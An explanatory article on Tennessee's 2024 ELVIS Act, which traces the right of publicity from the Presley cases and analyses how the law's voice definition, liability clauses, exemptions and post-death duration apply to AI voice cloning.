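# Tennessee's ELVIS Act: what the 2024 law on voices and AI voice cloning provides

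## Tennessee's law before 2024 and how the Act was passed

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, is a Tennessee law that gives people control over certain uses of their names, pictures and voices. Governor Bill Lee signed it on March 21, 2024, and it took effect that July 1. It amended and renamed the state's Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984 (the 1984 Act), which had not mentioned voices. The new law covers a person's real or simulated voice. It also allows civil suits against some of those who publish voice clones (speech or singing generated by software to sound like a particular person) or supply the software that makes them.

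### The right of publicity

Both statutes concern the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control certain uses of their identity, such as their name, picture or voice. A company that prints a singer's face on a cereal box without asking may have to pay the singer, even if the picture is flattering and the company bought it from the photographer. Copyright protects a particular song, recording or photograph, but not the sound of a voice itself.

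In the United States, the right of publicity is mostly state law. Sheffner (2024) wrote on behalf of the Motion Picture Association, in *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, that about half the states have a statute on it. Most of the others recognize the right through common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. These laws typically cover the use of a person's name, image, likeness or voice in advertising or on merchandise.

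The right of publicity grew out of the right of privacy, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in an 1890 law review article. Portable cameras were new then, and the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024) described to a House subcommittee how amateur photographers could secretly take pictures of strangers on a street or a beach. Famous people, by contrast, often want the public to see them and want to be paid for it. In 1953 a federal appeals court in New York recognized this interest in payment as a separate right, in a suit between Haelan Laboratories and the Topps chewing gum company. The court reasoned that exposure does not hurt the feelings of actors and ballplayers, but that they would miss the money, and that they could earn little unless they could grant an advertiser exclusive rights.

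Whether the right resembles privacy or property matters most when its holder dies, because a privacy right is personal and normally ends at death, while property passes to heirs. Courts had not settled the question for Tennessee when Elvis Presley died in Memphis on August 16, 1977.

### The Presley cases

Presley had licensed his name and face for bubble gum cards, clothing and jewelry since the 1950s. He assigned the commercial rights to both to a Tennessee company, Boxcar Enterprises, in which his manager, Tom Parker, held most of the shares. Two days after Presley died, Boxcar gave a firm named Factors an exclusive license to make Presley merchandise for at least $150,000 in royalties over the first 18 months.

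Factors was soon involved in two lawsuits. One involved a Memphis charity that was raising money for a bronze statue of Presley and gave an eight-inch pewter copy to anyone who donated $25 or more. A federal trial judge in Tennessee ordered the charity to stop distributing the copies. On appeal, Judge Merritt (1980) reversed that order in *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors Etc., Inc* and held that Presley's right ended when he died.

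Federal courts hearing disputes between citizens of different states must apply state law. Merritt found no Tennessee decision on the point, so he reasoned from general policy. He doubted that the hope of enriching one's heirs does much to make anyone sing or act, since people seek success for its own rewards. Judges would also have to decide, with little guidance, how long an inheritable right lasted, whether it was taxable, whether it covered politicians and generals, and where it conflicted with free speech. He noted that the law does not let heirs inherit a reputation or sue for libel of the dead. Because fame also depends on the public and the press, he thought it fairer to leave its commercial use open to everyone after the famous person died.

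The other suit concerned a memorial poster that Pro Arts, an Ohio company, published three days after Presley's death. Pro Arts owned the copyright in the photograph, but Factors argued that it still needed permission to sell Presley's likeness. A federal appeals court in New York first applied New York law and sided with Factors. When the case returned, Judge Newman (1981), in *Factors Etc., Inc. v. Pro Arts, Inc.*, concluded that Tennessee law governed the question and that his court should defer to Merritt's court, whose circuit includes Tennessee. Newman added that he would probably have upheld an inheritable right if he had sat on Tennessee's supreme court. Judge Mansfield dissented. He saw nothing to defer to, because Merritt had not relied on any Tennessee law. Meanwhile, a federal judge in New Jersey, in a case about a Presley impersonator, held that the right survived death under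 that state's law.

By 1981, then, federal courts recognized the estate's rights under New Jersey law and denied them under the law of Presley's home state.

### What the 1984 Act covered

Tennessee's legislature responded with the 1984 Act. Rowe's *The Wonder of Two*, a student case note from the University of Chicago, reports that Presley's estate worked to get the bill passed and that commentators called it the "Elvis law". The Act gave every individual a property right in the use of their name, photograph or likeness "in any medium in any manner". Heirs could inherit this right, but could lose it if they stopped using it.

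Before 2024, Tennessee law gave people only a narrow right to sue. The main liability clause, quoted by the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2015) in *Marshall v. ESPN Inc*, applied to a person who knowingly used someone's name, photograph or likeness without consent "as an item of commerce for purposes of advertising". The law defined a likeness as the use of a person's image for commercial purposes, and it exempted news, public affairs and sports broadcasts. Liability potentially extended to merchandise and fundraising as well, according to Rothman (2024) in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*. Federal courts did not extend the statute to performances, websites or creative works, according to *Tennessee*, Rothman's summary of the state's law for Right of Publicity Roadmap.

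The 1984 Act did not list voice among the attributes it protected. Rothman found this surprising because the state had a large recording industry and the statute was prompted by a singer's death. The omission attracted little notice for decades, but voice cloning made it important, along with the Act's limit to advertising. If someone had released a new song in 2023 in a convincing imitation of a country star's voice, the imitation would have used an unlisted attribute in a performance rather than an advertisement. Rothman concluded that the statute was too narrow to cover AI-generated performances.

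### Whether the common law already protected voices

Rothman also argued that Tennessee's common law probably protected voices before 2024. Her view depends on whether a common-law right of publicity still exists alongside the statute, and Tennessee's state courts and the federal courts have given different signals about that.

The main state decision is another Presley case. In the 1980s two nonprofit corporations were using his name. Fans had founded one to support a trauma center in Memphis, and the estate had founded the other to build a fountain across the street from Graceland, Presley's former home. The fans sued to dissolve the estate's corporation. In *State ex rel. Elvis Presley Intl. Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* (1987), Judge Koch wrote for the Tennessee Court of Appeals that Presley's right of publicity had survived his death. Koch began with Tennessee's broad concept of property,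 which includes anything of value that a person can possess and control to the exclusion of others. A celebrity can use, assign and make contracts about the right of publicity, so it is property during life, and Koch saw no reason to treat it as anything less after death. He added that celebrities build up their names as an asset for their families, that a license would lose much of its value if anyone could use the name freely once the licensor died, and that the public has an interest in not being misled about endorsements. He thought Merritt had got Tennessee law wrong.

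Koch stated that he was relying on the common law and not on the 1984 Act, which was by then three years old. (The estate did not win outright. It had known about the fans' corporation for more than four years before it made a claim, and Koch sent the case back so that the trial court could consider whether it had waited too long.)

Federal judges later disagreed. In 2014 college football and basketball players sued television networks and athletic conferences under both the statute and the common law for broadcasting their games without paying for the use of their names and images. Judge Sharp (2015), in *Marshall v. ESPN Inc*, dismissed the case and agreed with the defendants that the 1984 Act had replaced the common-law right. He noted that at least two earlier federal decisions had described the two rights as "coextensive", meaning that they have the same scope. He also cited the rule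 that a statute prevails where it conflicts with the common law. No Tennessee court had ever recognized a publicity right in sports broadcasts, and the statute expressly exempted them. The players pointed out that the 1984 Act described its remedies as cumulative, meaning that they add to those available under other law. Sharp replied that the legislature was entitled to define the right and had done so. Judge Kethledge (2016), in *Javon Marshall v. ESPN*, affirmed the dismissal in a two-page opinion and called the players' argument "a legal fantasy".

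Rothman (2016), in *Student Athletes Lose Sixth Circuit Appeal in Marshall v. ESPN*, agreed that the players should lose but objected to this part of the reasoning. She argued that state courts have final authority over state law, that Tennessee's courts had suggested a common-law right exists, and that the word "cumulative" is hard to reconcile with a statute that replaces everything else. Rowe makes the same argument and adds that no Tennessee state court has cited Sharp's decision. The Tennessee Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

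Sharp's two reasons lead to different results for voices. If the common law and the statute have exactly the same scope, a claim about a voice failed under both before 2024. If the statute displaces the common law only where they conflict, the claim could survive, because a statute that doesn't mention voices does not obviously conflict with a common-law right that covers them. Neither Koch's case nor the players' case involved a voice, and Koch described the right only in terms of name and likeness. A singer whose voice someone had cloned in 2023 therefore had a reasonable argument in Tennessee but no decision to rely on. Rothman considered adding voice to the statute useful and uncontroversial, but she criticized the bill's other changes, which she thought expanded liability far more.

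### The 2024 bill

The music industry's alarm grew quickly during 2023. Bart Herbison, who headed the Nashville Songwriters Association International, said he had watched AI tools go from writing awkward songs in February of that year to writing moving ones by October. Insurance Journal's *Tennessee Launches Effort to Protect Songwriters and Singers from AI Mimickry* (2024), an Associated Press story, quotes him calling the tools "freaky scary" and saying that songwriters talked about little else. The singer Luke Bryan later said he had received recordings on his phone and could not tell that the voice was not his.

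Governor Bill Lee announced the bill on January 10, 2024, at RCA Studio A in Nashville, where Dolly Parton and Willie Nelson had recorded. He said he wanted to ensure that AI tools could not replicate an artist's voice without consent. The Tennessee Governor's Office's *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024) also cites the economic importance of the state's music industry, which supported more than 61,617 jobs, contributed $5.8 billion to the state's economy and filled over 4,500 venues. The office argued that existing law did not specifically address cloning services that let users make fake works in another person's voice. In the same release, the songwriters' association said that adding the word "voice" would make it "crystal clear" that artists could take legal action over unauthorized AI recordings. This modest claim fits the uncertain state of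 the common law.

Lee's claim that Tennessee would be the first state to protect artists' voices was also overstated, since publicity laws elsewhere already covered voices in advertising and on merchandise, as Sheffner's account indicates. Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift's Home State Bans Musical AI Fakes in 'ELVIS' Law* (2024) says more carefully that Tennessee appears to have gone further than any other state. The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), has no provision on training AI systems, although Herbison had hoped to stop AI companies from training on artists' songs and voices without permission. It also does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and it protects every individual, not only musicians.

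House Majority Leader William Lamberth and Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson, both Republicans, sponsored the bill. Fifteen of the 44 House sponsors were Democrats. Supporters included the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the main organizations that collect royalties for songwriters. Lamberth's bill reached the House on January 24, according to DataGuidance's *Tennessee* (2024).

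The bill went first to a House subcommittee, which approved it unanimously on February 13. The Nashville Songwriters Association International (2024) lists the actor and singer Chrissy Metz and the songwriter Jamie Moore among the witnesses in favor. Film and technology companies opposed it. The Motion Picture Association warned the subcommittee that the bill could interfere with its members' ability to portray real people and events. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, objected that the draft was too broad and would have unintended consequences. Some people also worried that the bill would affect cover bands, and lawmakers replied that they did not intend it to. Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, shared the concern about breadth and feared that the law could deter legitimate speech, according to *ELVIS Act Becomes Law; Tennessee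 Safeguards Against AI Deepfakes* (2024), a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese.

The commerce committees of both chambers still approved the bill unanimously on February 27, after the singers Natalie Grant and Matt Maher and the songwriter David Hodges testified, according to the Recording Academy and HITS Daily Double's *Tennessee AI Protections Bill Moves Forward*. The roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes* show that the full House passed an amended version 93 to 0 on March 4 and the Senate passed it 30 to 0 on March 7. The enacted text also gives March 7 as the date of passage.

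Lee signed the bill two weeks later, ten weeks after the announcement. He signed it at Robert's Western World, a country music bar on Nashville's Lower Broadway, with Bryan and the singer Chris Janson beside him. The Tennessee Governor's Office repeated its January figures in *PHOTOS* (2024), and Lee thanked the legislature for "creating legal protection for our best-in-class artists and songwriters". He told reporters that Tennessee employed more people in music than any other state, and that artists have gifts that are "theirs and theirs alone, certainly not artificial intelligence". Kruesi (2024) reported in *Country music heartland Tennessee becomes first state to protect musicians from AI* that Lee and other supporters acknowledged that the law was untested.

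## What the Act prohibits from July 1, 2024

The Act added voice to the statute and created two new grounds for suing alongside the old one about advertising. A plaintiff who sues over a voice must first show that the sound meets the Act's definition of "voice". The definition covers any sound in a medium that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation.

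### The definition of voice

The Act does not define "sound" or "medium". Recordings, broadcasts and audio files clearly qualify, whether they contain speech or singing. Live imitation is a less clear case. An impressionist on a small stage may not be using a medium in the ordinary sense, yet the Act also allows suits against a person who "performs" someone else's voice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) listed cover bands and celebrity impersonators among the open questions, although lawmakers had said they did not mean to affect cover bands.

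The "particular individual" may be living or dead, because the statute's older definition of an individual includes both. Presley's voice therefore qualifies, but a software-generated voice that resembles no real person's does not.

The Act never mentions AI. It covers voice clones through the word "simulation," whose ordinary meaning extends well beyond AI. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* (2024) notes that the definition may cover an existing recording of someone's real voice, a digital imitation, and a human singer who can sound like another. *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes earlier cases about human imitators from outside Tennessee, in which a federal appeals court sided with Bette Midler in 1988 and Tom Waits in 1992 over advertisements that imitated their singing. The same paper describes the ELVIS Act as a ban on commercial uses of AI, but the enacted text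 is broader.

The Act is less clear on whether a voice can be a simulation by accident. In May 2024 OpenAI released a voice assistant that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice it. According to *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025), OpenAI said it had used a different actor but quickly withdrew the voice. "Simulation" suggests an attempt to imitate, and an actor who speaks naturally is not imitating anyone. But the definition does not mention intent, and a listener might readily attribute such a voice to Johansson.

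### Proving whose voice it is

The Act also does not specify who must be able to identify the voice. Rodgers takes "readily" in its dictionary sense of "without much difficulty" and concludes that the speaker need not be famous. A clone of the voice of David Carroll, a longtime Chattanooga radio and television personality, would qualify because people there would know him. So would a clone of an office worker's voice if colleagues recognized it. This reading fits the supporters' statements that the bill protected all Tennesseans, though a defendant could argue that a voice known to a dozen people is not "readily" identifiable.

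The sound itself must be identifiable, so putting a person's name on a recording should not be enough. If someone put a star's name on a song with an unrecognizable vocal, they would be using the star's name but probably not the star's voice.

Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether a judge could decide the point from the complaint alone or whether the parties would always have to gather evidence first. If they always had to, a defendant could rarely end a weak case early.

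Research from July 2026 suggests that results from voice-comparison software would be weak evidence by themselves. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, collected about 63 hours of samples from 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Kato tested programs that convert a few seconds of speech into a set of numbers, so that similar voices get similar numbers, and report a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Kato cloned some of the roughly 1,100 actors in the reference set and 65 freelancers who were not in it.

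When Kato made the clones with a system called Seed-VC, an off-the-shelf program trained on English speech missed 32% of the clones of actors in the set and wrongly matched 54% of the freelancers' clones to an actor in the set. A program trained on Japanese voice actors did better, missing 18% and wrongly matching 14%. A stricter threshold reduced the false matches but caused the programs to miss more clones.

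These rates do not carry over directly to a Tennessee lawsuit. Voice actors perform in many styles and are unusually hard to tell apart. A plaintiff also names the person whose voice is at issue, so nobody has to search through 1,100 candidates. However, Kato argues that thresholds based on real speech remain unreliable for clones even in one-to-one comparisons.

Human listeners make mistakes too. In a preliminary experiment Kato cites, 56% of 798 regular viewers of an online performer judged the performer's voice and another person's to be the same. Each viewer had only one trial per condition, but the result supports Kato's point that a claim about what listeners would recognize means little unless it specifies which listeners, a choice the Act leaves to the courts.

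### The three liability clauses

Once a plaintiff has established that a voice is involved, Section 47-25-1105(a) of the Tennessee Code provides three ways to sue. The advertising clause, paragraph (1), revises the 1984 rule. The publication clause, paragraph (2), covers people who make a voice or likeness public. The tool clause, paragraph (3), covers suppliers of technology. Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-25-1105* (2026) lists the ELVIS Act as the section's latest amendment.

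| Clause | Protected attributes | Defendant's conduct | Required knowledge | Commercial purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Using the attribute without prior consent | The use must be knowing | Advertising, selling or fundraising |
| Publication | Voice, likeness | Making the voice or likeness available to the public | That the individual had not authorized the use | None for a voice |
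| Tool | Photograph, voice, likeness | Supplying technology that mainly produces a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness | That the individual had not authorized distribution of the output | None for a photograph or voice |

A defendant's profit, or lack of it, does not decide liability under any of the clauses.

### The advertising clause

In the standard case under the advertising clause, a car dealer runs a radio commercial using a clone of a country star's voice. The star must show that the dealer knowingly used the voice, directed it at people other than the star, did so to advertise or sell something, and had no prior consent.

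In the advertising clause, "knowingly" applies to the use of the voice. Unlike the other two clauses, this clause does not also require the defendant to have known that the use was unauthorized. A dealer who wrongly believed that an advertising agency had obtained the star's consent may therefore have a weaker defense than someone accused under the publication clause.

Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024) shows that the Act also removed the words "as an item of commerce" from the 1984 clause. Rodgers connects the phrase with a case against a Chattanooga bakery, in which the Tennessee Court of Appeals ruled in 2014 that plaintiffs must prove that associating their identity with a product had value. Celebrities can usually prove this, but most other people cannot. Rodgers thinks the deletion probably makes it easier for private citizens to sue, although the defendant must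 still have been advertising, selling or raising funds.

A program does not become an advertisement just because it has sponsors. If a podcast with paid commercials plays a clip of a singer, the court must decide on the evidence whether the clip was so directly connected with the commercials that it served as advertising. The Act kept this rule from the earlier statute and extended it to voices.

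### The publication clause

The publication clause has no advertising requirement. If someone now released a new song in a convincing imitation of a country star's voice, the star could sue even if the song was free and promoted nothing. The star would have to show that the person who released it knew the star had not authorized the use. A parent or guardian must give the authorization for a child, and the executor or heirs must give it for a dead person.

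As Kato notes, liability under this clause depends on use and distribution, so a fan who makes a voice clone at home and plays it to nobody has not broken the law. It is less certain whether a person can be liable for sending a file to one friend, because that depends on whether the words "to the public" apply to every verb in the clause or only to the last one. *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) describes the Act more broadly than the enacted text does, saying that it makes it illegal to replicate a creator's voice without consent. (One of the Fowlers is a lawyer for SAG-AFTRA, which supported the bill, but wrote in a personal capacity.)

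The clause covers likenesses but not names. The statute still defines a likeness as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", as Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-25-1102* (2026) shows. Read literally, the law requires a commercial purpose for a silent fake video but not for a fake voice recording. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of real people, could lead to liability even without commercial use. This is correct for voices, but for images a court would have to set the definition aside, which the statute permits where "the context otherwise requires".

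A Maryland case shows why the change matters for voices. In April 2024, police there arrested a high school athletic director on suspicion of making and circulating a fake recording in which the school's principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording did not advertise anything, so it would have fallen outside Tennessee's 1984 Act. Rodgers suggests that the director could have faced civil and criminal liability under the ELVIS Act.

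The clause requires knowledge that the use was unauthorized, not that AI was involved. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that people who distribute a track are liable if they know that AI generated it, but the enacted clause does not provide that. A listener may know that a song is AI-generated but believe that the singer licensed it, while someone who leaks a genuine studio recording may know that the singer objects.

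The clause's breadth has drawn the most criticism. Latham & Watkins thought it could apply to social media sites and streaming services, and that its overlap with the advertising clause could remove the commercial requirement in many cases. Rothman objected in March 2024 that the clause does not limit the context of use, so it seemed to cover news reporting, documentaries, films and books. For example, a radio reporter who plays a recording of a mayor's phone call without the mayor's permission has made the mayor's actual voice available to the public.

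Rothman also warned that the bill would probably reach journalists and ordinary people who use online tools and share recordings. She wrote this right after describing the tool clause, but the publication clause fits the sharing of recordings better.

The knowledge requirement partly addresses this objection. Someone who reposts a cloned song believing it is an official release does not know that the use is unauthorized. A streaming service with millions of tracks probably does not know either, at least until the singer complains about one of them. Rothman conceded that the requirement might prevent extreme results, but thought it too early to tell whether courts would presume knowledge in some situations. Defendants can argue against such a presumption by pointing to a separate provision on advertising media, which applies to owners and employees who "reasonably should have known" of an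 unauthorized use. The publication clause has no such phrase, which suggests that carelessness is not enough for liability.

This does not help the radio reporter, who knows that the mayor did not agree, or a person who shares an obviously unauthorized clone as a joke. Both must rely on the Act's exemptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody, which apply only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. Rothman's objection is therefore stronger for journalists and satirists than for people who share a recording without knowing where it came from.

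### The tool clause

Under the tool clause, a person can sue the supplier of a technology even if someone else used it to make the offending recording. Latham & Watkins called this a new form of secondary liability, meaning liability for contributing to another person's wrong. The supplier need not have developed the technology. Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) notes that "makes available" could cover websites that collect other companies' tools or provide access to them. The tool clause also lacks the phrase "to the public", so supplying a single customer may be enough.

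Early summaries by Rodgers, Davis Wright Tremaine and the law firm Phelps Dunbar misquote the clause as covering technology that mainly produces "an individual's" voice without authorization. The enacted clause refers to "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice and adds a separate knowledge requirement, and both differences help defendants.

To violate the clause, a supplier must know that the individual had not authorized distribution of the photograph, voice or likeness that the tool produces. It does not matter whether the individual approved of the tool itself. Suppose a singer lets a company give music students a model of her voice for practice, but forbids anyone to release the results. The company's conduct fits the literal terms of the clause because it knows she has not authorized distribution of the output. If she instead allowed anyone to release songs in her cloned voice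 but disliked one company's model, that company would have a good defense.

The rest of the clause applies most simply to a downloadable model of one named singer's voice. The model's only function is to produce that voice, and the singer is particular and identifiable because the model bears her name. If the uploader knows that she never authorized recordings in her cloned voice, the singer has a strong claim. The operator of a website that hosts the file may also be liable, but she would have to prove that the operator had the same knowledge.

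A general service that clones any voice sample a user uploads is harder to classify. Its primary purpose is to reproduce voices, but the company offers it without any particular person in mind. Customers might clone themselves, a narrator who has agreed, or a star who has not. The company would argue that the clause requires a person who was identifiable when it supplied the tool. A plaintiff would answer that each time someone uploads a sample, the service's function is to produce the voice of the particular person in that sample, and could add that the governor's office had promoted the bill as a response to cloning services.

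The company's reading fits the words better. Every voice belongs to a particular person, so "particular" would add almost nothing on the plaintiff's reading. The company also usually does not know whose voice a user has uploaded or what that person has agreed to. Its position would be much weaker if it offered a menu of celebrity voices, since each one would resemble the single-singer model.

A music generator trained on recordings of many singers may be able to imitate a particular star, but its main function is to make new songs. Phelps Dunbar considers it unclear whether the clause covers tools with many functions or only those designed for voice cloning, because the Act does not define "primary purpose or function". "Purpose" suggests that courts should look at what the company intended and how it marketed the product, while "function" suggests looking at what the product does in practice.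 Even if users often asked for famous voices, the company could answer a plaintiff that imitating any single singer was not the product's primary function. Rodgers suggests that the clause might reach companies such as Google and Facebook because their platforms include AI tools, but this is difficult to reconcile with the word "primary".

In *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*, So (2026) reports that Presley's company has invoked the Act against the music generator Suno. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) reports an allegation that Suno allows users to generate songs that imitate Presley's voice. Under the tool clause, a plaintiff would have to prove that such imitation is the generator's primary purpose or function, not just that the generator is capable of it. The publication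 clause has no primary-purpose test, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company itself, and not only its users, had made the imitation available to the public and knew that it was unauthorized.

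## Exemptions, duration, who can sue and what they can recover

A defendant whose conduct fits one of the three clauses can still win if the use was exempt. The 1984 Act exempted only news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts. The ELVIS Act kept this exemption and added others for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; for portraying a person as themselves in a film or other audiovisual work; for fleeting or incidental uses; and for advertisements for exempt works.

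The Act does not define "fleeting" or "incidental". A cloned song heard for a few seconds on a shop radio behind a street interview would probably be both. The advertising exemption lets a studio put a singer's voice in a trailer, but only if the film itself is exempt. *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones* (Bailey, Pinkins and Pratt, 2024) describes the exemptions as fair uses under copyright law. The enacted text makes them fair uses only under this statute, so they would not help someone accused of copying a recording.

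### The First Amendment condition

Every exemption applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", the part of the U.S. Constitution that guarantees free speech. The old exemption had no such condition, so when college athletes sued the television networks in 2014, the networks were exempt simply because they had broadcast sports. A network that relied on the exemption today would also need its use to be protected by the First Amendment.

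Rothman argued that this condition removes much of the protection the list seems to offer. A judge who finds that a song is a parody must still decide whether the First Amendment protects it, so Rothman expected the scope of the exemptions to stay unclear for a long time. The text supports her, because a state cannot punish speech that the Constitution protects, whether or not a statute exempts it. Read literally, the list gives defendants nothing new. Defendants could reply that legislatures write lists for a reason, and that courts should presume the listed uses are protected. Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, a law firm's summary, calls the exemptions a potent defense for journalism and other expressive work, but predicts that Tennessee courts will have to clarify their limits.

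The condition could matter even for news. Zhang (2025) describes the case of Zacchini, a "human cannonball" who performed for a paying audience. A reporter filmed the act and broadcast it without his consent. In 1977, in its only decision to date on the right of publicity, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the broadcast of his entire act. If a Tennessee station showed a singer's whole performance on the evening news, the 1984 exemption would have covered it, but the new one might not. A radio reporter who plays a recording of a mayor's phone call is much safer, because the recording conveys information and does not replace a show that people would pay to see.

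### The Sixth Circuit's tests

Federal judges in Tennessee would look first to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. It has used more than one test to weigh free speech against the right of publicity in cases under other states' laws.

The civil rights figure Rosa Parks sued the hip-hop duo OutKast and its record company for using her name as a song title. In *Parks v. LaFace Records* (2003), the Sixth Circuit adopted a test from *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, a case the actress Ginger Rogers brought over the film *Ginger and Fred*. Under this test, Right of Publicity Roadmap explains, the First Amendment protects the use of a celebrity's name in a title unless the title is "wholly unrelated" to the work or is a disguised advertisement. Schwimmer Legal (2003) reports that the court reversed a ruling that had ended Parks's case without a trial.

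Five weeks later the Sixth Circuit decided *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003), a dispute over a painting of Tiger Woods's victory at the 1997 Masters golf tournament. A company to which Woods had assigned his publicity rights sued the publisher, which was selling 5,000 small prints at $100 each and 250 larger ones at $700. Judge Graham wrote that selling a work for profit does not reduce its constitutional protection.

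Graham relied partly on the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It generally allows people to use someone's identity to convey information or ideas, including in unauthorized biographies, novels and films. It does not protect the use of a name solely to attract attention to an unrelated work, and a work with substantial falsehoods may lose protection. The court also asked whether the painting was transformative, meaning that the artist had added enough of his own expression to a literal depiction of Woods. It contrasted the painting, a collage of several images, with the nearly photographic drawings of the Three Stooges in a California case. In the passage that Schwimmer Legal quotes, the court found "substantial transformative elements" and ruled for the publisher, with one judge dissenting.

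Two Supreme Court decisions from 2023 have made these tests less secure. *Deepfakes and Dog Toys* (Murray, 2024) describes the first, a unanimous ruling for the whiskey maker Jack Daniel's against the seller of a dog toy that imitated its product. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, at least some justices expressed distaste for a trademark test similar to the one in Parks's case. The other decision, over Andy Warhol's use of a photograph, narrowed the meaning of "transformative" in copyright law. Neither case concerned the right of publicity, so the Sixth Circuit's decisions still bind federal trial judges in Tennessee, though not the state's own courts or the federal court in California where Presley's company sued Suno.

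### A parody song and a biographical film

A comedian who mocks a country star's many songs about trucks by releasing another one in a clone of the star's voice needs the parody exemption, because the publication clause covers the release. Graham's opinion discusses a helpful precedent, in which another federal appeals court protected trading cards that caricatured baseball players and ridiculed their careers. The comedian's lyrics make a similar kind of comment, but the cards exaggerated the players' features, while a good clone copies a voice closely. A judge who focused on the voice might find nothing transformative in it.

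The comedian should probably still win, because a parody works only if listeners recognize its target. The defense would be weaker if the song fooled people into thinking the star had released it. If the comedian used the clone for an ordinary love song, calling it a parody would not help, because the song would not comment on the star. A song that used the star's voice to mock a politician would be harder to decide. The Act lists satire as well as parody, so the star need not be the target, but the comedian might have to explain what the voice had to do with the joke.

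The exemption for audiovisual works addresses film companies' concern about portraying real people. It covers a portrayal of someone as themselves unless the work "is intended to create, and does create" a false impression that it is an authentic recording in which the person took part. A plaintiff must therefore show both that intent and that effect.

A film in which an actor plays and sings as a dead country star should qualify easily. The Restatement lists films among the uses it protects, and Loeb & Loeb (2013) describes a Sixth Circuit case in which the soul singer Sam Moore sued under Arizona law over a feature film. The court ruled for the film company, saying that the right of publicity does not forbid the mere use of a person's identity in a movie.

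If the studio cloned the star's voice for the soundtrack, viewers would know they were watching an actor but might think they were hearing real recordings. The studio would argue that the film as a whole misleads nobody, and the heirs would reply that the songs do. The Act does not settle whether a court should judge the whole film or a single scene. A notice in the credits would help the studio show that it did not intend to deceive. A documentary that presented a cloned voice as a genuine private phone call would probably lose the exemption.

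The exemption also does not cover sound-only works, because the Act uses copyright law's definition of an audiovisual work, which requires a series of images. The studio could not rely on it for a soundtrack album, nor could a producer for a biographical podcast. Both would have to rely on another exemption or directly on the First Amendment.

### Media that carry advertisements

A separate provision protects the owners and employees of advertising media, such as newspapers, radio stations and billboards, when they carry someone else's unlawful advertisement. Before 2024 they lost this protection only if they knew the use was unauthorized. The ELVIS Act also removes it if they "reasonably should have known".

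If a radio station airs a car dealer's commercial that clones the voice of a star famous for refusing endorsements, a court might conclude that the station should have asked about permission. The lower "should have known" standard matters mainly under the advertising clause, because the publication clause requires actual knowledge. The statute's list of media is not exhaustive, so websites that sell advertising could probably claim the same protection.

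### How long the right lasts after death

The right of publicity passes to a person's heirs even if the person never made money from their identity. The heirs keep the right for the first ten years after the death, whether or not they use it. They can lose it later if someone proves that they made no commercial use of the person's identity for two years after that period. If a singer died in January 2030, her heirs could not lose the right before January 2042. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that heirs must claim the right within ten years, but the statute does not require this.

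The 1984 Act had similar periods, but the ELVIS Act made the rule easier for recording artists' heirs to satisfy. Commercial "use" now includes the commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person's name, photograph, voice or likeness is readily identifiable. If the singer's albums remain on sale, her heirs may keep control of her voice without licensing new products. Right of Publicity Roadmap concludes that the right could last indefinitely, although it considers the statute not entirely clear.

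The statute does not make clear who must sell the albums. It ends the right when an executor, assignee, heir or devisee (someone who inherits under a will) stops using it, but a record company usually owns and sells the recordings. Someone who wanted to use the voice freely could argue that the company's sales are not the heirs' use. The heirs have the better argument, because the new definition refers only to whether a recording is available, not to who sells it. The definition would also do little for most singers' families if they had to sell the albums themselves.

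The rule favors performers over everyone else. An office worker's family has no albums on sale and is unlikely to license his voice, so it could lose the right 12 years after his death. A backing singer's family could also lose it then if nobody could readily identify her on the records. BillTrack50's *TN SB2655* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in February 2026, that would have extended the first period from ten years to 100. The bill died that April. It would have made little difference to the family of a star whose music stayed on sale, but it would have given most other families almost 90 more years of control.

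### Who can sue

Anyone whose voice a defendant has used unlawfully can sue, and heirs or others who hold the right can sue after the person's death. The enacted text protects "every individual" and has no residency requirement, although Bailey and colleagues wrote that the Act covers only Tennessee residents. A court might still have to decide whether Tennessee law applies to a dispute with little connection to the state.

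The ELVIS Act also lets a record company sue if it has a contract for a recording artist's exclusive services or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings. The company does not need to own the artist's publicity rights, and the Act does not require the artist to agree to the suit. An exclusive contract with an actor does not give a film studio the same right.

Bailey and colleagues describe a record company as suing on the artist's behalf, but the Act does not specify who keeps any money recovered. It awards damages to "an individual", defined as a human being. A company that lost sales to a voice clone might therefore be able to stop the clone but not recover its own losses.

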